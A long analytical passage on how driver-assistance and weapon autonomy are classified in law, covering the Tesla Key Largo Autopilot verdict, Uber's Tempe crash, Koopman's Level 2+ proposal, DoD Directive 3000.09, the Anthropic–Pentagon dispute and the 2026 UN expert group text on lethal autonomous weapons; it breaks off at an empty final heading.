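A manufacturer that keeps its feature at Level 2 may still have to pay for a crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S home through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

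Nobody had to prove that Autopilot was more than driver assistance. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that the court allowed the jury to consider two defects in a system that plainly needed an attentive driver. The first was that Autopilot would switch on where it was not designed to work. Tesla's instructions restricted it to divided highways without cross traffic, but McGee was on a two-lane county road. The second was that the car did too little to check that he was paying attention. In three months, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for ignoring its warnings, including once on the fatal trip, and each time he could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive.

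In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the award was $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026, and Tesla's appeal is before the Eleventh Circuit.

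In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), business groups supporting the appeal argue that everyone knew a driver had to monitor such a system. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode its safety features, and the groups say no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs proposed limits on where Autopilot works, a camera watching the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The groups object that these were not standard in 2019 and that the braking could have caused other crashes. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least cap punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. The cap would be about $128 million on the jury's figures.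 A Florida bill to limit manufacturers' liability for such systems died in committee in March 2026, though its sponsor can file it again.

If the verdict survives, Level 2 manufacturers in Florida will have a strong financial reason to build in some human oversight. The first alleged defect amounts to a failure to prevent the feature from running outside its operational design domain, a safeguard J3016 expects only from Level 3 upwards. But a jury reached this result six years after the crash, and another jury might weigh McGee's conduct differently.

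### The supervisor in Tempe

In December 2016, before one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Uber put test cars on the streets of San Francisco without a permit. It argued that the cars were not autonomous under California law because they needed a person to monitor them. The DMV rejected this argument and revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Uber then sent its cars to Arizona, which required no such permit. Under J3016, the manufacturer's description settles a car's level, but a regulator that has its own definition and is willing to enforce it can reject that description.

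After the crash in March 2018, Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. A year later, prosecutors announced that they saw no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted the safety driver for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. *Unsafe At Any Level* records that Uber had by then installed systems to detect inattentive drivers. The company had also sold its self-driving division.

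Uber was developing cars that would need no driver, so under J3016 a supervisor in the driver's seat would not have reduced the feature to Level 2. That classification did not protect Uber's supervisor from prosecution. A company may need a permit for a feature at a higher level, but a legislature that also wants to change who is prosecuted must provide for that separately, as the UK Parliament did for the user-in-charge.

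### What federal regulators can see

Federal safety powers depend less on the declared level. Since 2021, an NHTSA standing order has required manufacturers to report certain crashes involving Level 2 or more highly automated features. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* that Tesla's data showed driver assistance was on when a Model Y turning left killed a teacher from Batavia. It was also on when another Model Y left Interstate 35 in Missouri and its driver died, and Tesla redacted parts of its filing on that crash, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver*.

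NHTSA can also investigate defects at any level of automation. Electrek reports that its inquiry into how Tesla's software handles poor visibility covers 3.2 million vehicles and has reached the engineering-analysis stage. These powers let the agency respond to a dangerous feature, but they do not require a manufacturer to get approval before selling one. S&P Global (2026) reported in February that Congress has been seeking a federal framework for self-driving cars. If that framework applies only from Level 3 up, it will not cover a car that its manufacturer describes as supervised.

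### Regulating by what the car does at a junction

Koopman has proposed a trigger for stricter regulation that does not depend on how the manufacturer describes the car. In *Regulating Automated Vehicles with Human Drivers* (2021), he described a "Level 2 loophole" that lets companies put test vehicles on the road without the oversight that testing should bring. To close it, he suggested in *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024) that a feature that keeps to one road, even if it changes lanes, should stay at Level 2. A feature that can turn at a junction or take a slip road would be Level 2+, and the law would regulate it like Level 3.

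Koopman chose this line because a car that handles junctions does nearly everything, so its driver stops paying attention and then has to react quickly to a rare mistake. Left turns are especially hard to supervise, since the driver may not realize that the car has failed to detect an oncoming vehicle until the car has begun to pull out. Koopman wants the car to keep everyone safe until the driver is ready again, which might take 10 or 30 seconds. The test is also easy to apply, because an inspector can see whether a car turns left and doesn't need to read the manufacturer's letters or guess at its plans.

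SAE has rejected intermediate levels. "There are no in-betweens!", one of the people behind J3016 told SAE's own magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021). Excluding them matters for a taxonomy whose categories depend on who does which part of the driving, but a legislature can draw its line wherever it sees a danger. Koopman knows that J3016 forbids the term but still asks lawmakers to define it.

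The test may also miss dangerous cars, which is a more serious problem. The Autopilot function in Key Largo was not built for junctions, and this contributed to the crash when the car reached one. McGee's car would have stayed at ordinary Level 2 if judged on that function alone. Koopman accepts that simple lane-keeping has also killed people, and would deal with it separately through driver monitoring and limits on where the feature works. We have little data on how much more dangerous the junction features are. Koopman observed in 2022 that the federal crash reports came without figures for miles driven, so nobody could reliably calculate crash rates from public data.

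Manufacturers could also design features to avoid the legal definition. A car might ask its driver to tap the indicator before each turn, and lawyers would then argue about whether the feature was capable of turning by itself. Koopman concedes that edge cases remain, probably over the meaning of "roadway", but these seem easier to resolve than disputes about intent.

The instruction to treat Level 2+ like Level 3 is the hardest part of the proposal to draft. Level 3 imposes duties on the manufacturer, but it also lets the user stop watching the road, which would be dangerous in a Level 2+ car if the software still needed supervision. A legislature that adopted the junction test would therefore have to impose the Level 3 duties on the manufacturer while keeping the driver's duty to watch.

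## What a weapon may do after activation under US policy

Koopman would regulate a car more strictly if it can turn at a junction. US military policy also singles out one function, choosing what to attack. The main text is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 original, describes it in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* as the first major update since then. The directive binds the department's officials and commanders, so a company that makes drones has no duty under it unless a contract imposes one.

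### Who selects the target

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without ...". Engaging a target means using force against it. As in Chesterman's definition, "further" means that only intervention after a starting point counts, and here that point is activation. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new text dropped "human" before "operator", but the change matters little because the glossary still defines an operator as a person.

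Operator-supervised autonomous weapons choose their own targets, but an operator (a "switch" in Baum and Laux's terms) can end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. The weapon itself may still find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, control when to fire and steer to the point of impact. A homing missile that locks on after launch also qualifies if the crew's tactics make it likely that its seeker will find only the selected targets. Nobody has to watch the missile in flight, because a person selected the targets before launch.

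The Israeli Harpy drone of the early 1990s could detect and destroy enemy radar emitters without an operator choosing a particular radar. Tan's July 2026 Just Security article, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. A weapon therefore does not need modern AI to meet that definition.

One of the two main definitions depends on a weapon's capability ("can select"), and the other on its intended use ("intended to only engage"). A weapon that can choose targets fits both definitions if the military intends to use it only on targets chosen by a person. The rules on approval resolve most of this overlap.

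### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the military fields it, or makes it available for operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

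Before development, the officials examine the weapon's design and the plans for testing it. They must verify, among other things, that the weapon will keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intends, and that the plan for using it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they need a completed legal review and look for evidence from realistic tests, including evidence that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways. If the military later makes a substantial change to the algorithms or the intended targets, the weapon may have to go through the pre-development and pre-fielding reviews again.

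Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review, although they still go through the department's ordinary approval procedures.

| Weapon | Who selects the target | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, with no intended autonomous mode | Operator | No |
| Operator-supervised, defending staffed bases, crewed platforms or deployed uncrewed vehicles against equipment | Weapon, though an operator can stop it | No |
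| Autonomous, using only non-lethal and non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some jamming | Weapon | No |
| Any other autonomous weapon, supervised or not | Weapon | Yes |

The exemption for defensive weapons exists because missiles may arrive too fast, or in too great a number, for a ship's crew to approve each interception. It applies only when the weapon targets equipment, not people. The 2023 text extended it to weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, and the analyst Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. Under an operator's supervision, the robot could defend itself against an incoming drone without senior review, but the exemption would not cover selecting a soldier as a target.

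The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The earlier version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), did not allow a waiver of the legal review within that process. The 2023 text no longer states this exception, but it still separately requires the armed services to review the legality of their weapons.

The Defense Department decides for itself which weapons are exempt. It must document the reasons, but outsiders have little chance to check them. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

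### Why the directive is neither a ban nor a human-in-the-loop rule

The directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons or require a human to approve every attack, though people sometimes think it does. The senior review would have no purpose if the directive banned the weapons under review, and a weapon can pass that review without any confirmation step. Tan thinks that, on a natural reading, the military does not currently authorise the deployment of offensive fully autonomous weapons. But the directive establishes only that such a weapon would need approval, not whether any has received it, and Tan accepts that the department has not directly said that it is not deploying them.

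The directive requires the department to design both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. This duty applies even to weapons exempt from senior review. It also means the controls must show trained operators what the weapon is doing and give them clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

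The directive does not define "appropriate". Tan cites a 2016 statement at the United Nations in which the United States explained that the wording was deliberately flexible because the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances. A commander may exercise that judgement before launch by deciding where the weapon will search, for how long and for what. For example, searching for radars over empty desert for half an hour might involve enough human judgement, but the same search near a civilian airport might not, because the commander could not be confident that every radar the weapon found would be military.

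This flexibility suits a department whose weapons range from torpedoes to missile interceptors. It also makes the duty hard to enforce, because two commanders could apply the same wording to the same weapon and reach opposite conclusions. Requiring human confirmation before a weapon fires would be easier to verify, but it would rule out some defensive weapons that work only if they fire before a person could respond.

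### A drone that waits for permission

The Altius 600 and 700 drones, made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and carry out a whole mission by themselves. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop. But in a 2023 interview that Tan cites, its chief executive said that once the drone has identified a potential target, the operator must decide whether to attack, which puts the operator in the loop. Tan concludes that the drones could be autonomous but are reportedly used as semi-autonomous weapons, and that autonomy depends partly on the choice to let a weapon act alone.

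Under the directive, whether a weapon needs senior review depends on how the military intends to use it. If the military intends to use the drone only with the confirmation step, the drone is exempt, even though it could attack without it. If the military also intends to use an autonomous mode, the drone counts as autonomous for this purpose and needs the review, even if its operators confirm every attack for years.

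As in the dispute over Tesla's software, the same machine can fall into either category. But the military both classifies the drone and controls its settings, while Tesla cannot make its customers watch the road. Under the directive, commanders also need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions. An officer who removed the confirmation step in the field without that approval would breach the directive, regardless of the intended use recorded in the drone's paperwork.

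A drone that needs permission to attack becomes useless when an enemy jams its radio link, so the temptation to remove that requirement would be strongest then. The 2012 version of the directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be built so that they would not choose new targets after losing communications. The 2023 text omits that sentence and relies on a more general rule that a weapon must either end an attack it cannot complete as intended or obtain more input from its operator.

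It may also be hard to establish afterwards which mode a weapon was using. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council said that the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, was used in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out its precision strikes.

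### A tank formation that scatters

In Tan's hardest case, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to destroy a particular formation of enemy tanks, which aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. The attack looks semi-autonomous at launch, because a particular tank formation is one of the directive's examples of a specific target group. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. Tan considers it uncertain whether the swarm may then hunt for them individually, and thinks doing so would arguably break the link to the human judgement behind the original target selection.

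The directive defines a specific target group as a discrete group of potential targets, excluding a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. The definition does not require the members to stay together. A military lawyer could therefore argue that the operator selected these tanks, and that they are still the same tanks wherever they have gone.

That argument works if the swarm can identify the tanks the operator selected. Suppose the operator selected ten, and a surveillance drone tracked each of them from that moment and sent their positions to the swarm. Every tank the swarm attacked would then be one the operator had chosen, so the weapon would still be semi-autonomous.

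If nobody tracked the ten tanks, after 20 minutes they could be anywhere in a circle of more than 300 square kilometres, because a tank moving at 30 km/h covers 10 km in that time. A swarm searching that area for the right model of tank may find vehicles from another unit that no operator has considered. The operator has in effect chosen a type of tank within an area. The directive does not accept that as a specific target group, so the swarm is selecting the targets.

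The rule for homing missiles suggests that the attack could still count as semi-autonomous if the brigade has good reason to believe that there are no other tanks in the search area, because the swarm will then probably find only the selected ones. On this reading, the classification depends on both the swarm's software and what the brigade knows about the area, which a reviewer in Washington cannot know in advance.

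The directive is clearer about cases where the swarm can no longer carry out the attack its commander intended. The swarm must then stop or get more input from the operator, and with its radio jammed it can only stop. A commander could avoid this by intending from the start for the swarm to hunt any tanks it finds, but the brigade would then be using the swarm as an autonomous weapon and would need senior approval. Tan also finds it unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the swarm went on to violate the law of armed conflict.

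### Why cyber capabilities fall outside

The directive does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", and the 2012 version had a similar exclusion. It would therefore not require senior review of an AI agent that chose which enemy computers to attack, or require the agent's designers to allow for human judgement. The law of war and other military rules could still restrict the operation.

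Under US policy, the human oversight required for disabling an air-defence radar depends on the method used. A missile that searches for radars and chooses one to destroy is an autonomous weapon that needs senior review. A drone that finds the radar and jams it may be exempt from that review, but it must still allow appropriate human judgement. Malicious code that spreads through the enemy's network and shuts the radar down is outside the directive, even if it selects the radar by itself and has much the same effect on the enemy.

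The directive gives no reason for the exclusion. The reason may be that the definition of target selection fits cyber operations badly, since code may pass through many computers before it reaches the one it is meant to affect. That would be a better argument for a separate rule for code than for having no rule here. The directive also leaves out mines, although a mine needs no further human input to attack whatever sets it off.

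### Software that proposes targets

The directive also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so it may not cover software that reads surveillance data, ranks possible targets and recommends a plan of attack. Such software is decision support because it informs a human decision without carrying it out. If an officer approves the recommended target and a guided missile destroys it, the missile is semi-autonomous because a person selected the target, even though software found and recommended it.

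Human judgement may be weak at this point. If the software proposes 300 targets an hour and one officer approves each, the officer has 12 seconds per target. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that critics raised this concern at a hearing in Washington on 16 September. The requirement of appropriate human judgement still applies to the missile, but it concerns how the department designs its weapons. Although one could argue that a rushed approval fails this requirement, the missile's design may be faultless.

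Tan notes that the company Scale AI promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out multi-step actions and propose courses of action to commanders. He finds it unclear where this falls in the Pentagon's categories. The classification depends largely on how broadly one defines the system. If planning software sends its chosen target straight to a drone, which attacks without an operator's approval, the software and drone together can select and engage a target and so form an autonomous weapon system. If a person approves the target before the drone receives it, the directive covers the drone but not necessarily the software that chose the target.

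The directive requires rigorous testing of weapons that incorporate AI, including checks that their algorithms can be reprogrammed rapidly. It has no equivalent rules for AI that helps to plan an attack without being part of a weapon. This gap is narrower than the one described in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, which reports that the directive does not cover specific testing protocols for AI.

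### The order to update the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Secretary of War, his administration's name for the Secretary of Defense, to issue an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also requires annual reviews of the directive to keep up with AI. In mid-August, the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 version. No revised text appears to have been public by early December, although the department could have issued one without announcing it.

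The memorandum calls for AI that respects the chain of command and is "controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A person on the loop could meet this definition, and perhaps someone who examines the results afterwards could too. The memorandum does not mention the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not order the Pentagon to remove it.

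If Congress put a human-judgement requirement into law, the Pentagon could rewrite or waive it only if the statute allowed this. The House Armed Services Committee approved its fiscal 2027 defence bill on 4 June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). A Senate committee approved a version with rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include such protections (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*). Congress appears not to have settled a final text by early December, so the Senate provisions do not yet bind anyone.

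### "Fully autonomous weapons" in the Anthropic dispute

A supplier can also try to set limits by contract. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

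Public discussion of the dispute often refers to "fully autonomous weapons", a term that Directive 3000.09 does not use. A ban on such weapons would cover a supervised missile interceptor on a ship if the term means every weapon the directive calls autonomous, but not if it means only weapons that no person can stop. Under either definition, Claude could probably rank targets for an officer to approve, because the directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous when a person selects its targets. A company that wanted to prevent this use would have to prohibit it separately.

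The appeals court's decision does not resolve the ambiguity, because its reasoning does not depend on which weapons count as fully autonomous. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

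The June memorandum makes it harder for any supplier to enforce such a limit. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or prevent its use, without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier could still define "fully autonomous weapons" in its contract if the government agreed, but it could not switch off its model on its own judgment that a commander had violated the limit. In practice, the Pentagon's own definition would be the one that matters. That definition binds no other country, and a UN expert group has been negotiating a separate text.

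## Capability or purpose in the 2026 international text on weapons

The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons likely to cause unnecessary suffering or to harm civilians indiscriminately. The group, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. It decides by consensus, so one state can block a text that all the others accept.

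### The words of paragraph 25

On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, containing elements of a possible future instrument. Paragraph 25 determines which weapons those elements concern. The international lawyer Aurel Sari quotes the paragraph's opening sentence in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). It describes such a weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", both "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

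The group calls this a working characterisation and qualifies it in three sub-paragraphs. Sub-paragraph A concerns people who set or choose the targets, B concerns uses that kill nobody, and C leaves room for later understandings. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists drafts of the text or suggestions for it dated 18 December 2025 and 5 June, 7 July, 31 August and 3 September 2026.

### Identify, select, engage

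Under the US directive, the test is whether a weapon can select and engage targets. The UN text adds a third function, identifying them. The chair had dropped identification from an earlier draft, and Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the chair had restored it by January 2026.

A definition that requires a weapon to identify, select and engage targets is narrower than one that requires it only to select and engage them. Suppose an analyst marks 40 vehicles on a road as military, and a drone that cannot tell an army truck from a bus picks three of them and attacks. The drone selected and engaged the targets, but the analyst identified them. The definition would cover this drone if it read "identify and/or select", but not if it required both. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation warned that the wrong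 linking word would exclude such systems, though the transcript prints "and" where the sense requires "and/or". The adopted sentence uses "and". It would still cover a drone that could identify the vehicles itself, even if an analyst identified them instead.

By December 2025 the chair had also replaced "user" with "operator" in the definition, and the adopted text refers to a human being "operating the system". A commander who plans a mission from headquarters uses the weapon but might not be operating it, in which case the planning would not by itself count as intervention. The December draft, GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), also specified that the operator's intervention must be absent "in the execution of these tasks". The adopted opening sentence omits this phrase, so sub-paragraph A determines how the definition applies when a person gives instructions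 beforehand and then leaves the weapon to work.

### When a person has chosen the target

Every autonomous weapon starts with some human instruction, even one as general as to look for tanks. The December draft could still cover a weapon when an operator had set the parameters of its targets. The first sentence of the adopted sub-paragraph A keeps that rule. The second sentence makes an exception for a specific target, or a "specific group of targets", that people have chosen. Without such an exception, the text might cover a homing missile that a crew fires at a particular ship.

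On 31 August the delegations debated where to put the word "specific", as a United Nations (2026) transcript shows. Bangladesh wanted "a group of specific targets", because "a specific group of targets" could let a machine choose individual targets within a broader category. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, had suggested the same change, and Panama and Colombia supported it. South Korea agreed with the chair that the change would be redundant.

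Ireland objected that any human choice becomes outdated, because the operator's original assessment gets less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels. If an officer checks at 9 a.m. that a column of trucks is military and a drone attacks it at 3 p.m., the attack is based on information six hours old. Brazil had proposed tying the exception to the time and circumstances of the attack, and Ireland thought that would close the loophole.

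Before the group adopted the report, the chair recorded an understanding of the disputed phrase. Under that understanding, a specific group is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. A weapon that decides which objects within a category to attack is covered. This gives Bangladesh most of what it wanted without moving the word. But the chair's statement did not mention time, so, like the US directive, it doesn't settle the case of the tanks that scatter before the drones arrive.

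### Loss of life and loose networks

Several states wanted the characterisation to mention killing. South Korea proposed adding "with lethal force", and Israel welcomed those words, according to a United Nations transcript. Panama replied that "lethal" has no legal basis in the law of war, which also protects civilians from injury and their property from damage. As a compromise, the opening sentence refers to loss of life, but under the December version of sub-paragraph B, a weapon could still fall within the characterisation even if it could also be used only to injure people or destroy objects.

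The weapon therefore has to be able to kill, whether or not it kills anyone in a particular attack. A drone that blows up radars is covered if the explosion could kill a radar's crew, even if nobody is there. A drone that can only jam radars is not covered, although the US directive treats it as autonomous if it selects its own target.

A separate argument concerned the paragraph's opening words. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which Sari takes to mean components the weapon needs to work. He gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The station would not be part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without the data. The chair maintained that the new wording, "operating together", conveys the same meaning. Sari doubts it, because sensors and software can operate together with a weapon in much looser combinations.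 In a network, one sensor may find a target today and another tomorrow, so it may not be possible to say in advance which components make up the autonomous weapon.

The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI concluded that an earlier version of the text would not cover AI decision-support systems, such as software that proposes targets. The adopted wording makes this exclusion less certain, because software that could send a target straight to a drone might count as part of the weapon even if an officer normally approves each target. Sari warns that states might then have to review ordinary sensors and analytical tools as parts of a weapon under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol, and he finds it unclear whether the group intended this.

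### What a purpose test would have let out

Some delegations wanted to limit the text to weapons designed to attack without human intervention. Ireland opposed "designed to" as another loophole. In his statement before the adoption, the chair said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, including the manner of engagement, and that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing." The group had considered tests based on a system's design purpose or primary function but had not adopted them.

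A purpose test would have excluded several kinds of weapon that can choose their own targets. The Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission but reportedly wait for an operator's permission to attack, would be outside the text if their maker had designed them for that confirmation step. An armed patrol drone would be exempt under a primary-function test if its main job was surveillance, even if its software could find and attack vehicles by itself. A state could describe an anti-radar weapon as designed to destroy equipment, although its warhead also kills the people working inside. Each exemption would depend on a description written by the manufacturer or the armed forces, just as the level of a driver-assistance feature depends on how its manufacturer describes it.

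The capability test removes that incentive, because a manual telling operators to approve every target does not change what the drone can do. But it also makes the definition much wider, so that it includes weapons that people always supervise, and it raises the question of when to judge capability. If a manufacturer sells a drone with its autonomous attack mode switched off, and the operator can switch it on from a menu, the drone seems clearly to have the capability. If engineers would need six months to write the missing software, it seems equally clear that it does not. The chair's statement does not deal with the case in between, where a routine update could convert the drone overnight.

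Sub-paragraph A also fits poorly with a pure capability test, because whether people have determined a specific target depends on the mission, not on what the weapon can do. A state could therefore argue that the Altius falls outside the text whenever an operator has picked the target. The chair would presumably answer that the exception is for weapons that can only attack what people have chosen, but he did not put it that way.

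His statement has limited legal weight. It is recorded in a United Nations transcript produced by automatic speech recognition, which the UN does not treat as an official record, and his remarks about purpose explain paragraph 25 but are not part of its text. If states eventually turn the paragraph into a treaty, courts could use the statement as evidence of what the negotiators meant, mainly where the wording is ambiguous. No delegation disputed it at the time. Only Türkiye spoke, and it addressed other paragraphs, though it added that it regards the characterisation as merely descriptive.

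### How national definitions differ

States had come to the talks with very different ideas of an autonomous weapon. In a 2018 paper to the group, China listed five features, including that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started and that it could learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. For years, British military doctrine reserved "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher-level intent. An oversight duty based on either description would have applied to hardly any existing weapons.

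| Text | What the weapon does | What keeps a weapon outside |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | Carries out the whole task without human control, and learns | Among other things, a person can stop it |
| US directive, 2023 | Selects and engages targets | An operator selects the target or specific target group |
| UN draft, December 2025 | Identifies, selects and engages targets | An operator intervenes in carrying out these tasks |
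| UN text, September 2026 | Identifies, selects and engages targets, with loss of life | People determine the specific target or group |

The US and UN texts are the closest to each other, since both cover weapons with an operator who watches and can stop an attack. They differ most on a weapon's intended use, which can exempt it from the Pentagon's senior review but not from paragraph 25.

### The duties that follow

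A weapon that meets the characterisation falls under the rest of the report's elements. The chair summarised these in September for the committee preparing the treaty's Review Conference, according to another United Nations transcript. Among other things, they require control and human judgement to ensure that attacks comply with the law of armed conflict, and they require that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect. The group discussed exercising control through measures such as limits on the types of target, limits on how long and over what area the weapon operates, and a means of deactivating it in time.

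An officer who restricts a drone to attacking radars, within a 10-kilometre square and for one hour, has only set parameters, so the drone still meets the definition of an autonomous weapon. But those restrictions may also be how the officer exercises the control that the text requires. Baum and Laux describe this kind of oversight as being on the loop in advance. It allows the definition to stay broad without requiring a person to approve every attack.

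States still dispute how much the duty requires. Türkiye stated that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and should not be read as requiring constant, direct control over a weapon. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also found that the final report did not fully reflect the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

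### Whether anyone can verify a target in advance

Limits set before launch can satisfy the law only if people can make the necessary assessment by then. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its objectives are military. A working paper by Sari (2026) examines what this duty requires when a machine selects the target.

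His first premise is that verification concerns a specific object. An officer may know that enemy tanks are lawful targets in general, but still has to establish that the thing about to be hit is an enemy tank and not, for example, a covered tractor. The second is that an autonomous weapon selects its object after activation. Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter version of Sari's argument, treats the capacity to select a target without human intervention as the core of the definition. It follows that there is not yet a specific object to verify at activation, so the operator cannot complete verification then, however careful they are.

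The ICRC, by contrast, holds that people must make their assessment before they activate the weapon, because the law places its obligations on people and an activated weapon can strike without further human intervention. On this view, the people responsible must limit the weapon's targets, area and duration of operation tightly enough that their assessment still holds when it attacks. If they cannot, they should not activate it.

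Two of Sari's examples show how the problem varies with the weapon. One is the Harpy drone, which attacks radars whose signals match those in its memory. Before launch, an operator can establish which radars the enemy uses and whether civilian ones operate nearby. But the particular radar it will attack may not be switched on yet, so nobody can verify that target. Once the radar starts transmitting, its signal may identify its type but not show that it has been moved next to a hospital.

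The SPICE-250, an Israeli glide bomb, can work in two ways. A crew can give it the position and image of a particular building, and the bomb then steers there by comparing its camera feed with the stored image. People can verify the building before release, and the bomb only has to hit it. The bomb can also recognise a type of target, such as an air-defence launcher, in the area where the crew expects one. In that case the crew has verified that the type is military and has good reason to expect one there, but if the launcher has moved, the bomb itself has to select the object that matches.

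The same bomb therefore raises Sari's problem on some missions and not on others. A capability test cannot distinguish between these missions, so the duties attached to it must vary by mission. For the first mission, the crew's check of the building may be enough. The second needs either a further check after the bomb has found a possible target, or a search area so small that it contains very little besides the intended target.

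A defender of the ICRC's position can point to the word "feasible". The law does not require an operator to examine the object after launch if that is impossible, and a thorough check of the area beforehand might be all that anyone can do. But a commander who chooses a weapon without a data link has made the later check impossible, and it would be odd if that choice reduced the duty. The argument is more persuasive when none of the available weapons has a data link.

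Sari's first premise is difficult to reject, because the law protects particular people and buildings, not categories of them. But accepting it does not settle who must carry out the later check. A person could examine the object once the weapon has found it and then approve the attack, which would restore the confirmation step. Or the weapon's sensors could check the object against criteria set by people. That would allow attacks to continue when the enemy jams the radio link, but would leave final verification to a machine, which the ICRC wants to avoid. The ICRC's limits make a wrong match less likely but do not supply the missing check.

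### What the Review Conference decided

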